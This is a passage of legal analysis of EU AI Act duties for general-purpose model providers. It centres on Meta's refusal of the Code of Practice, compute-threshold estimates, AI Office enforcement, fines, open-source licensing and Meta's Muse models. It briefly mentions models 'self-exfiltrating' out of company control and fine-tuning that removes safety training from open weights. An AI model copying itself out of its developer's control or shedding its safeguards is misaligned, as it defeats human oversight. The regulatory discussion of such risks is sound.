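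The rule cannot cover every provider that does not comply with a standard, although the word "or" in the sentence literally means that it does. That reading would include signatories, yet the same paragraph lets providers rely on a code until a standard is published. The European Commission does not read the rule literally either. It asks xAI for alternative means of compliance only on transparency and copyright, the subjects of the two chapters that xAI did not sign.

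### What the Commission expects

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says that providers that have not signed the Code have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these ensure compliance. It suggests a gap analysis, which compares what the company does with each measure in the Code.

These expectations do not all have the same legal weight. The duty to report follows fairly directly from the Act, since the Commission cannot assess measures it does not know about. The gap analysis is only an example of how a company could explain its measures. It could instead go through the Act's articles and annexes without mentioning the Code. But the AI Office knows the Code well and would probably make the comparison itself. A company that does it first can at least explain each difference in its own terms.

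According to the guidelines, companies that have not signed the code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout a model's life. This is because the AI Office will know less about how they comply and will typically need more detail, including about changes to a model after release. A company that updates its model every few weeks could have to answer such requests regularly.

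Barry Scannell and Leo Moore of the law firm William Fry questioned how voluntary the Code really is, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. Their doubt is reasonable because a company that rejects the Code as overreach is still expected to compare its practices with the Code.

In the comparison, the company can show for each of the Code's measures that it does the same thing, that it does something else that works as well, or that the Act does not require the measure. It does not have to adopt the Code's measures. Meta could use the third option to argue its claim of overreach in detail, which Kaplan did not do in public.

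### The steps in order

Most of the work is the same whether or not a company has signed. Signatories and non-signatories differ mainly in how they choose and justify their methods.

| Step | Basis in the Act | Evidence to keep | Position of a signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether the model is in scope | Articles 3 and 111 | Estimate of training computation, date of first release in the EU | Same |
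| 2. Notify the Commission if the model passes the systemic-risk threshold | Article 52 | The notification and any arguments against classification | Same |
| 3. Prepare documentation | Article 53(1)(a) and (b) | Dated versions of the files for the AI Office and for downstream providers | Same duty, with the Code's form as an aid |
| 4. Adopt a copyright policy | Article 53(1)(c) | The policy, crawler settings and logs, data licences | Same duty, but the Code specifies measures |
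| 5. Publish the summary of training content | Article 53(1)(d) | Each published version | Same, on the same mandatory template |
| 6. Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Article 55(1)(a) and (b) | Test protocols, raw results, reasons for each release decision | Same duty, but the Code specifies a process |
| 7. Set up incident reporting and security | Article 55(1)(c) and (d) | Incident log, security tests, records of who can reach the model | Same duty, but the Code sets deadlines and a security goal |
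| 8. Report the measures and explain why they are adequate | Articles 53(4) and 55(2) | A gap analysis or similar document | Shows that it follows the Code |

Steps 2, 6 and 7 apply only to models with systemic risk. The open-source exemption can remove step 3 for other models.

Lindgate, an invented company, has not signed the Code. Its model is closed, meaning that customers can use it through an app or programming interface but cannot download it. Lindgate must first estimate how much computation the training took, and the guidelines accept two methods for doing so.

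One method uses the design of the model. For large language models of the standard dense type, in which all parameters work on every piece of text, the approximation is:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model is trained on. If Lindgate's model has 300 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, the result is 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

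The other method uses the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips, the training time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed the chips reached. Suppose Lindgate used 16,000 chips for 60 days, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and reached 40% of that speed. The total would be about 3.3 × 10^25 operations.

The two estimates differ by about a tenth. The Commission accepts an estimate that the company honestly believes to be accurate to within 30%, if the company records its assumptions. Both of Lindgate's figures are more than three times the 10^25 threshold, so the model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and Lindgate must notify the Commission.

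The rules on what computation to count matter more for a model near the threshold. A company must count the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating non-public synthetic training data, including data it discarded. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which it distilled a smaller one. A company could therefore produce a very capable model by distillation and stay under the threshold, although the Commission could still designate that model.

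Lindgate cannot wait until release to do this calculation, because the European Commission says providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Lindgate knew the planned size of the model, the data and the number of chips before training began.

A company that expects trouble meeting its duties can tell the AI Office how and when it will comply. In its guidelines, the Commission promised particular consideration for companies that had no model with systemic risk on the market before August 2025, and it did not limit this to signatories.

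A company that has not signed can still fill in the Code's Model Documentation Form, which would be an easy way to cover nearly everything in the AI Act's documentation annexes. The Commission can amend those annexes as technology develops, so the company must check its files against the current version.

*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a client alert from the American law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises providers to keep their technical documentation, information for downstream providers, copyright policy and training summary consistent. If Lindgate's public summary lists a data source that its confidential file omits, the AI Office would probably first ask why.

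Under the guidelines, a company does not have to retrain a model from before August 2025, or make it unlearn data, if this is impossible for actions already taken, if information about the data is missing, or if recovering that information would be disproportionately hard. But the company must disclose and justify these cases in its copyright policy and its public summary.

A company that has not signed can design its own risk assessment, but Article 55 still requires it to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations and adversarial testing. The Commission plans to take into account that outside evaluation is a young profession whose methods may be inconsistent. This helps a company explain why it has not yet used outside evaluators, though the explanation will become less convincing as the profession matures.

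The company has less freedom over what counts as a serious incident than the Act's definition suggests. According to the guidelines, the AI Office considers serious cybersecurity breaches covered, including theft of a model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of the company's control. A company could still dispute this in court, but it would have difficulty claiming an honest misunderstanding because the regulator has published its view.

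### A worked gap analysis

Lindgate now has to explain its measures. The following extract covers six of the Code's measures, but a complete analysis would cover all three chapters.

| Code measure | Legal duty | What Lindgate does instead | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | Article 53(1)(a) and (b) | Keeps its own file, arranged by the items in Annexes XI and XII | Dated versions, with an index to the annexes | None |
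| Contact point and complaints procedure for rightsholders | Article 53(1)(c) | Audits its crawlers and datasets every three months | Audit reports, crawler logs | Rightsholders cannot report a failure that the audit misses |
| Assessment of the four named risks, with tiers and safeguards | Article 55(1)(a) and (b) | Runs public question-and-answer benchmarks and forbids dangerous uses in its terms | Benchmark scores, terms of use | No adversarial testing and no technical safeguards |
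| Independent outside evaluators | Article 55(1)(a) | Uses an internal test team that reports to the board instead of the product managers | Protocols, raw results, board minutes | No check by anyone outside the company |
| Incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Article 55(1)(c) | Reports every serious incident within two days, including theft of the model | Written procedure, incident log, results of a practice drill | None |
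| Security goal that covers insiders and criminal groups | Article 55(1)(d) | Holds a certificate under ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security | Certificate, auditor's report | No proof that the model itself would withstand these attackers |

Lindgate's substitute for the incident deadlines would probably satisfy the AI Office. Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and Lindgate applies the Code's shortest deadline, two days, to every incident. Its procedure also covers stolen parameters, which the AI Office considers part of the duty. The drill shows that the staff can meet the deadline. Lindgate may not know all the facts by then, but it can send a first report and complete it later.

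Lindgate's substitute for the risk assessment would probably not show compliance. A benchmark of biology questions measures what a model knows, but does not show whether a determined user could get practical help with a weapon. Terms of use will not stop someone who is planning an attack. Lindgate also cannot argue that the Code asks too much here, because Article 55 itself requires adversarial testing and mitigation. To show compliance, it would have to let specialists try to extract dangerous help from the model, preferably also from a version without safeguards. It would then have to add filters or other protections, test them, and record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

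The outcome for outside evaluators is harder to predict. Recital 114 mentions internal testing as an acceptable option, and Lindgate has separated its testers from the people who want to sell the product. But the AI Office would read this row together with the one on risk assessment, where Lindgate's internal team produced nothing better than benchmark scores. Those results give the Office little reason to trust internal testing, so a company that wants to avoid outside evaluation needs unusually good tests of its own.

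Lindgate can also argue, probably correctly, that the Act does not require a complaints procedure. But it might be wiser to set up an email address for rightsholders, which costs little, and only dispute whether the Act requires outside evaluation, where much more is at stake.

The ISO 27001 security certificate is useful but incomplete evidence. The guidelines allow the AI Office to take technical standards into account when it assesses cybersecurity. But ISO 27001 covers how an organisation manages security in general, and a company can hold the certificate while too many employees have access to its model. A test in which hired experts try to steal the model's parameters would be better evidence.

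A company that fills in the last column honestly gives the AI Office a list of its own weaknesses and can no longer claim that it was unaware of them. This matters because the Commission can fine a company only for intentional or negligent conduct. Hiding the gaps is still worse, because the AI Office can ask about each one, and a misleading answer to a formal request is itself a ground for a fine. It is less clear whether that ground covers a misleading gap analysis that the company volunteered. A company would do best to add a date by which it will close each gap.

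### How the AI Office can check the answers

The AI Office prefers to begin with talks, and Wilson Sonsini notes that these "technical compliance dialogues" may intensify now that the office has formal powers. A company can send its explanation without waiting for them. If talks fail, the office has three increasingly intrusive powers.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for incorrect answers. The company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete. Wilson Sonsini recommends deciding in advance who handles such requests and who checks the facts. This matters more for a company outside the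 Code, which can expect more requests.

**Evaluations.** The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, if the answers to an earlier information request are insufficient to assess compliance. The office can also do so to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. A thorough gap analysis can therefore help a company avoid the first kind of evaluation, but hardly helps it avoid the second.

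Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, the European Commission may ask for access to source code, the model's parameters and the computers that host the model, including the same access that the company's own employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators are testing.

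The Commission may appoint outside experts for this work, but must first consider their ties to the provider and its competitors, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. The company can object in writing to an expert it considers biased or unqualified. A company that refused the Code partly to avoid outside evaluators may therefore still face evaluators chosen by the Commission.

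Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a company that ignores these requests.

The Commission's power to demand ordinary compliance covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and authorised representatives, but not Article 55. It can demand that a company mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If Lindgate had no copyright policy, the Commission could tell it to write one. To make Lindgate add safeguards against biological misuse, the Commission would first have to test the model. It could still fine Lindgate for breaching Article 55 without testing the model or demanding safeguards first.

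A company can also settle by offering, during a structured dialogue with the Commission, to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and declare the matter closed. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. A company that refused the Code's voluntary commitments could therefore end up with compulsory ones, though it would have negotiated them for its own model and they might be narrower than the Code.

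In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The July 2026 regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement appears likely at first sight. A company might challenge this power in court by arguing that an emergency ban goes beyond what the AI Act authorised the Commission to write, which was rules on evaluations and on the procedure for fines.

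The AI Office has sources of information besides the companies themselves. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for businesses that build on a provider's model. An employee who knows that the company's gap analysis is wrong can report it. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

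The AI Office's staffing may be the tighter limit. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Companies that have not signed the Code need more attention per model, because each has its own method to assess. If the AI Office is short of staff, it may concentrate on these companies and leave signatories mostly alone, or it may not have time to make the extra requests it has warned of.

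### The maximum fine for Meta

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a small developer could face a much larger maximum fine relative to its turnover than Meta could.

Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025. A fine in 2026 could be at most 3 per cent of this, which is about $6 billion, or somewhat more than €5 billion at 2025 exchange rates. The limit for a fine in 2027 would depend on Meta's revenue for 2026.

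The maximum fine is lower than under other EU laws that apply to Meta. Christoph puts the maximum at 6% of turnover under the Digital Services Act and 4% under the General Data Protection Regulation. The maximum is also a poor guide to the actual fine, which must be proportionate to the infringement. A company that promptly supplied a missing document would not be fined billions, but one that sold a dangerous model for years without testing it might be.

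An order to withdraw a model could cost Meta more than a fine. Meta builds its models into products it offers across Europe, so it would have to replace the model or switch off the features that depend on it.

### Procedure and time limits

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. Under the July 2026 regulation, the company then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. Three weeks is short for a dispute about how to test an advanced model. The Commission can extend the deadline if the company gives good reasons, but meeting it will be much easier for a company that has kept its evidence in order from the start.

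The company can ask to see the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full versions, and they may not share them with the company. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold some documents even from them. Meta's own engineers might therefore be unable to read a competitor's evidence about what counts as good testing, and would have to rely on outside experts to answer it.

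The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct. If the conduct continues, the five years begin when it ends. A formal step in the investigation restarts the period. The regulation names four examples:

- a request for documents or information
- a request for access to a model
- an invitation to a structured dialogue
- the opening of proceedings

However often the period restarts, it ends after ten years, not counting time during which the case is before the Court of Justice.

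Suppose Lindgate sells a model without proper risk assessment until March 2027 and then corrects the problem. The Commission would normally have until March 2032 to fine it. If the AI Office sends a request for information in March 2030, the deadline moves to March 2035. Another request in 2034 could extend it only to March 2037, the ten-year limit. Lindgate should therefore keep its test results for at least a decade, even for models it has retired.

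In October 2026 the Commission proposed similar rules for AI systems, which do not cover the duties of model providers (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A model is the underlying technology, and a system is a product built with it, such as a chatbot. The Digital Omnibus gave the Commission sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for systems that are part of very large online platforms.

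The draft has the same five-year period and ten-year limit as the July regulation, but it lists six steps that restart the period instead of four. It also allows only outside advisers to access the file. The Commission accepted comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

Both sets of rules can affect Meta. If it builds an assistant on its own model and offers it on Facebook or Instagram, the model falls under the July regulation and the assistant under the October draft. The Code helps only with the July regulation because it covers the duties of model providers, so signing it would not have spared Meta supervision under the October draft.

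Facebook and Instagram must also comply with the Digital Services Act, which the Commission enforces alongside the AI Act. Under a recital of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission may use what it learned under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Meta may therefore have to explain the same product twice, but it keeps some control over how the Commission uses its answers.

### Following the Code without signing it

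A company could also follow most of the measures without signing the Code. This would let it avoid a public commitment and leave out the few measures it considers overreach.

A company that has not signed the Code could argue that it adheres to it by doing everything it asks. The wording of the Act gives this argument some support, since Article 53(4) allows providers to "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance and does not mention a signature. The Commission evidently disagrees, because in its note on xAI it bases the need for alternative means on xAI having signed only one chapter. A company that has not signed should therefore expect to have to show compliance through alternative means, whatever it calls its method.

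A company that has not signed would have a strong case wherever it follows the Code's measures. The Commission has found those measures adequate for showing compliance, and it would struggle to explain why they become inadequate when a non-signatory carries them out. The company's gap analysis would be short because it would have few differences to report. Lindgate, for example, could replace its weak risk assessment with the Code's process and keep its internal test team, which would then be the only important difference it had to defend.

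A company that has not signed is also not bound by the rule that companies sign whole chapters. If it objects only to outside evaluators, it can adopt the rest of the Safety and Security chapter and argue about that one measure.

The company would still give up the advantages of signing, such as a seat on the Signatory Taskforce. It would also have a weaker case for a lower fine, because the Commission would have no commitments under a code to take into account. The Commission could, however, consider the company's good conduct when deciding what fine is proportionate.

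The company would also have to tell the AI Office what it is doing, because the office cannot distinguish a company that follows the Code without reporting it from one that has done no work. If the company publicly announces that it follows the Code, it makes much the same commitment as a signatory but does not get the benefits of signing.

A company willing to carry out every measure in the Code is better off signing, and it can withdraw later. Following the Code without signing makes sense for a company with a few serious objections and enough lawyers and engineers to defend them. Meta has the resources, and its complaint that some measures go beyond the Act would fit this approach. But it would be politically awkward, because Meta would have to show the regulator that it could carry out most of a Code whose draft Kaplan had called unworkable.

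## How the rules treat Meta's open-weight and closed models

When Kaplan rejected the Code, Meta was publishing the weights of its leading models. It now keeps its strongest models closed and publishes the weights of others. Its duties under the AI Act depend on each model's licence and on whether the model carries systemic risk.

### What the open-source exemption covers

The open-source exemption removes the two documentation duties and, for providers outside the EU, the duty to appoint an authorised representative. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and innovation and are already fairly transparent, because anyone can inspect the weights, the architecture and the instructions for use.

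Published weights, however, don't show which books or websites the developer used for training, or whether it respected rightsholders' opt-outs. Open-source providers must therefore still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

The exemption saves Meta only a modest amount of work, mainly preparing the confidential file for the AI Office. Meta's large Irish subsidiary could act as its representative, and the company publishes, along with the weights, much of the information other developers need.

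The exemption ends when a model carries systemic risk, and the developer then has the same duties for an open-weight model as for a closed one. Releasing the weights makes a dangerous model easier to study but does not reduce the danger, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Recital 112 of the Act acknowledges that compliance measures may be harder to carry out after an open release.

### Which licences count as open source

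Under the guidelines, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. If one of these rights is missing, the provider loses the exemption. The licence may require users to credit the developer or to share their own versions on similar terms. It may also forbid uses that seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the ban is proportionate and does not single out particular groups.

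The European Commission lists some terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on passing the model on
- a duty to get another licence once a product has more than a certain number of users
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses

A developer also loses the exemption if it makes money from access indirectly, for example by offering the model only on its own website alongside advertisements. The same applies if it requires personal data in return for access, unless it uses the data strictly for security. A developer can still sell optional support or a premium version without losing the exemption.

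Meta called its Llama models open source, but their licences fail the guidelines' test for open source. The licences for Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 require a company to ask Meta for permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. The guidelines rule out user limits, with no exception for limits so high that most developers can ignore them.

A second problem is that the Llama 4 terms withhold the rights to multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies based there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal. The Commission lets developers verify who their users are, but does not let them discriminate unfairly by country of origin.

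This European restriction does not free Meta from the Act. A developer can avoid becoming a provider in the EU if it clearly excludes the EU market, both for its model and for products that other companies build on it. The Llama 4 terms let Europeans use such products. If an American company built an app on Llama 4 and offered it in France, Meta would be the provider of the model inside it.

Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, easily meets the licence requirement for the AI Act's open-source exemption. Anyone may use, change and sell the licensed material if they keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. A developer that chooses it must still publish the model's architecture and adequate information on its use, including the model's capabilities and limitations.

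### Which models pass the computing threshold

The formula from the guidelines, computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens, shows roughly where Meta's models stand. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The model's training compute is almost four times the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, so the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The open-source exemption would therefore not have covered it even under a more permissive licence. Because the model was released before August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to make it comply with the Act.

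A small model needs an enormous amount of data to reach the same threshold. For 30 billion parameters, the calculation is:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 30 billion) ≈ 56 trillion tokens

That is more than three times as much data as Llama 3.1 was trained on. The largest training sets among the sample models in the guidelines had 36 trillion tokens. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on that much data would take about 6.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly two thirds of the threshold.

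The formula works only for dense models. Llama 4 is a "mixture of experts", so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. The European Commission also gives a more general method, which counts the operations the model performs. For a mixture of experts, this roughly means using the number of active parameters in the formula instead of the total.

Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick are both well below the threshold. Each has 17 billion active parameters. Meta trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens, which gives about 4.1 × 10^24 operations, and Maverick on about 22 trillion, which gives about 2.2 × 10^24.

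When Kaplan refused to sign the Code, Llama 3.1 405B was probably the only open-weight Llama model above the systemic-risk threshold. Meta was also training Llama 4 Behemoth, which had 288 billion active parameters and would have exceeded the training compute threshold several times over. The Safety and Security chapter is hard to apply to open-weight models, but this mostly affected models Meta still hoped to release.

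### How the guidelines count distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The computation used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller model's total, but the computation used to generate private training data with the larger model does. If the smaller model starts from existing weights, the computation used to produce those weights also counts.

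The guidelines are less clear about another common method, in which both models process the same text and the smaller one is trained to match the larger one's predictions. The general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, so the larger model's processing of that text should probably count too.

It could make a difference in an extreme case. Suppose a company trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, and a larger model with 42 billion active parameters processes all of them. Running a model takes about a third of the computation of training it, so the larger model adds 2 × 42 billion × 36 trillion, or about 3.0 × 10^24 operations. The total is then 9.5 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

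The Commission treats everything a company does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life, and it mentions distillation as one of the techniques that blur the boundary between models. On a broad reading, a distilled model could count as a stage of the larger one, with the same systemic risk. A narrower reading, which treats the two as separate models, is more convincing where the smaller model has a different design and its own training run. Under the broad reading, it would make little sense for the guidelines to leave out the computation spent on the larger model.

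### Meta's models of 2026

Meta placed all of its Muse models on the market after August 2025, so it has no extra time to comply for any of them. The following table assumes that Meta offers them in the EU.

| Model | Release | Weights | Duties that probably apply | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | All general duties, and probably those for systemic risk | Training computation |
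| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open, under Apache 2.0 | Copyright policy and public summary | Amount of training data and of computation by the larger model |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed | All general duties and those for systemic risk | Training computation |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open, under Meta's own licence | All general duties, and probably those for systemic risk | Number of training tokens |

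*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Muse Spark, the first model in the series, was closed. The open-source exemption therefore cannot apply to it. Meta's own figures put it fourth on one index of capabilities, with 52 points against 57 for the leaders, so Meta could try to argue that it was not among the most advanced models. But if its training passed 10^25 operations, Meta would have to prove that claim, and would owe the systemic-risk duties while the Commission considered it.

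**Muse Glimmer** is the clearest case for the exemption. Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that it has 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, and runs on a single consumer graphics card. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu and colleagues, 2026) states that Meta's researchers distilled it from Muse Spark. The simple formula applies because Glimmer is a dense model, and by that formula it would have needed a very large amount of data to pass the threshold. Meta probably owes only the copyright policy and the public summary for it. The Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk, but this seems unlikely given its size.

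Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026 through its API and its coding tool, Muse Code. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the model matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work. Meta published no benchmarks to support this. But Wang's description comes close to the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, and Meta would find it awkward to tell the Commission that the model is behind its leading competitors after telling customers that it matches them.

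**Muse Spark Open.** Three days later, Meta released the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as a version of Muse Spark that Meta had previously kept closed. As of September, Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of the newer Muse Spark 1.3.

The licence makes it doubtful that the release qualifies for the open-source exemption, although the release looks like a candidate and Kitson presented it as a decision in line with Article 53. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". Other developers presumably have to pay or ask for permission. Either requirement is disqualifying under the guidelines, so Meta probably has to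 prepare the full documentation.

The model probably also carries systemic risk, which would make the licence irrelevant. With 42 billion active parameters, it would reach the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 4 Scout a year and a half earlier. Private synthetic data and later fine-tuning would add to the total. Meta did not give the number of tokens or the computation in its announcement, so this is an estimate.

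Meta gave the model extra safety training before publishing the weights. This training may help Meta meet its duty to mitigate risks, but it cannot remove the model from the systemic-risk category. The European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to declassify a model, because the underlying risk still needs continuous attention.

### Whether the Code's measures work for public weights

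The open-weight objection to the Code is strongest for models like Muse Spark Open. Some of the Code's measures cause less trouble than the objection implies, but others are real obstacles.

The Code's suggestions for monitoring a model after release include following public forums, social media and software repositories, collecting reports from users, and paying people who find flaws. To detect serious incidents, a company can also use press and police reports, research papers and incident databases. An open-weight developer can do all of this, and the Code does not expect it to watch every copy of its model. The developer will miss a criminal group that runs the model on the group's own computers until the group causes visible harm. But the reporting deadlines start only when the developer learns of its model's involvement in a serious incident, so it would not break them by failing to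 detect one.

Other measures fit open weights quite well. The Code accepts a public download as one way to give outside evaluators access, and its security measures apply only until the company publishes the weights.

Withdrawing an open-weight model is only partly effective. Meta distributed Muse Spark Open through four download sites and seven companies that host it for customers. It could remove the files and ask the hosts to stop, but it could not delete private copies. Those copies would matter less for Muse Spark Open than for Glimmer, because Muse Spark Open is larger and few people have the hardware to run it. Meta recommends two Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, which most hobbyists cannot afford but a well-funded criminal group can. Withdrawing Glimmer would achieve little, because it runs on an ordinary gaming computer. Its Apache 2.0 license is also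 irrevocable, so hosts could lawfully refuse a request from Meta to stop offering it.

The hardest problem is safeguards, which the Code requires to withstand deliberate attacks, including fine-tuning, and to suit the way the company releases the model. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, can stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Meta released Muse Spark Open with support for fine-tuning software. Most developers will use this software for harmless reasons, but it would also help someone who wanted to undo the safety training.

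Someone who removes the model's safeguards would rarely take over Meta's duties, because that requires using more than a third of the original training computation, and removing safeguards takes far less. If that person cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is also far more than they would need. Meta would remain the only provider responsible for the model, even though it would have no control over the altered copy.

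An open-weight developer therefore has to make its most important decision before release. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, strip the safeguards from a test version, and measure what that version can do. It can publish the weights if the stripped version is safe enough, and should otherwise keep the model closed, at least for a time. The Code mentions such a delay as a possible safeguard. Meta did something similar with Muse Spark 1.2, releasing the weights only after it had a newer model.

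The main drawback of the Safety and Security chapter for a company like Meta is that it may have to hold back some models it would like to publish. That pressure also comes from Article 55, which requires adversarial testing and mitigation from signatories and non-signatories alike. An AI Office evaluator who tests an open-weight model will surely try to fine-tune it.

### What Mistral's signature shows

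Committing to the Safety and Security chapter evidently does not stop a developer from publishing the weights of a very large model. When Mistral accepted the chapter in July 2025, its signature was weak evidence of this because it kept some of its best models closed. It has since released the weights of Large 4 while remaining a signatory. Large 4 has a trillion parameters, and Kitson describes it as a challenge to the Chinese open-weight developers.

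This still does not prove that the chapter works well for such models. Large 4's trillion parameters do not by themselves put it above the threshold, because the computation depends on how many are active and on the amount of training data. If the model falls below the threshold and the Commission has not designated it, Mistral may not have to apply the chapter to it. Better evidence would be a signatory's published report on an open-weight model with systemic risk that explains how the company accounted for the removal of the model's safeguards.

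### Whether open weights still justify Meta's refusal

The argument does not apply to Muse Wonder, because it is a closed model and Meta can observe how customers use it, change its safeguards and switch it off. Meta also seems to have accepted part of the reasoning behind the safety rules. Kitson reported that Wang said the company generally does not publish its most advanced technology, for security as well as performance reasons.

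The argument still applies to one important model, Muse Spark Open, and Meta may publish more like it. For such models, Meta could reasonably worry that signing would commit it to safeguards that no open-weight developer can guarantee. Without signing, it can argue that weaker measures are adequate when combined with careful tests before release. However, it would have to convince the AI Office, and it would lack the Code's helpful provisions on monitoring, access for evaluators and when the security duty ends.

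Open weights are at most a reason to refuse the Safety and Security chapter. They do not explain why Meta refused the Copyright chapter, because the copyright duty applies to both open and closed models. They are also no reason to refuse the Transparency chapter, because a model that qualifies for the open-source exemption does not need the documentation, and Meta has to prepare it for any other model anyway.

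## What Meta has published, and how the rules have been enforced since August 2026

Most of the evidence the AI Act requires from providers goes to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders cannot check whether Meta has shown "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta has, however, published training-data summaries, a safety framework and a series of safety reports.

### Meta's summaries of its training data

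The public summary of training content is the fairest basis for comparing Meta with companies that signed the Code, because every provider must fill in the same Commission template. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark is a second version, dated 8 July 2026. In it, Meta names its subsidiary Meta Platforms Ireland as the provider and gives 8 April 2026 as the date the model reached the EU market. Meta also answered no to the template's question about whether the provider has signed the Code.

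Meta confirms that it used every main type of data listed in the template: public datasets, data licensed from rightsholders, private datasets from other third parties, pages collected by crawlers, synthetic data and user data. The user data includes people's interactions with the model as well as data from Facebook and Instagram.

Providers only have to give the amount of data as a range. Meta reports more than 10 trillion tokens each for text, for images and video, and for audio, so the total is above 30 trillion. This helps a little with the question of whether Muse Spark carries systemic risk. If the model has 42 billion active parameters, like the version whose weights Meta released in October, the minimum computation is:

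6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10^24

That is about three quarters of the 10^25 threshold, and the real amount of data may be much larger.

Elsewhere Meta gives little detail. It uses the same sentence to describe the text, the images and the audio, saying that the content comes from public sources, third parties and its own products. It names no datasets under the heading for large public datasets. It attributes the synthetic data to "a collection of generative AI models" without identifying them. It refers readers to a page for web developers instead of naming its crawlers and the main websites they visited. It gives the same link when asked how it respects opt-outs from AI training, and adds that the page may change.

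Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, a December 2025 assessment by a university research centre, quotes the linked page. The page names Meta's training crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, and explains how to block it with robots.txt. Two other Meta crawlers may ignore robots.txt, one when a user has asked for a page and the other during security checks. Publishing such information is one of the few things the Copyright chapter adds to the Act, so Meta already does part of what signing would have committed it to do.

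But a newspaper publisher who reads this page learns only how to keep Meta's crawler out in future. To find out whether Meta has already trained on its articles, the publisher would need the list of websites, which is missing from the summary.

The dates are also confusing. Meta writes that it collected data up to June 2026, two months after the model went on sale. The revised summary probably also covers Muse Spark 1.1, an update that Meta released the day after the revision. But the only model name on the document is "Muse Spark", and a reader cannot tell which data went into which version of the model.

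Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Image, an image model, has almost the same wording. Meta dated it 6 July 2026, one day before the model reached the EU market, so it was on time. Meta reported the amounts of text and audio training data as each between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range. It gave only a link for synthetic data.

### How the summaries compare with those of signatories

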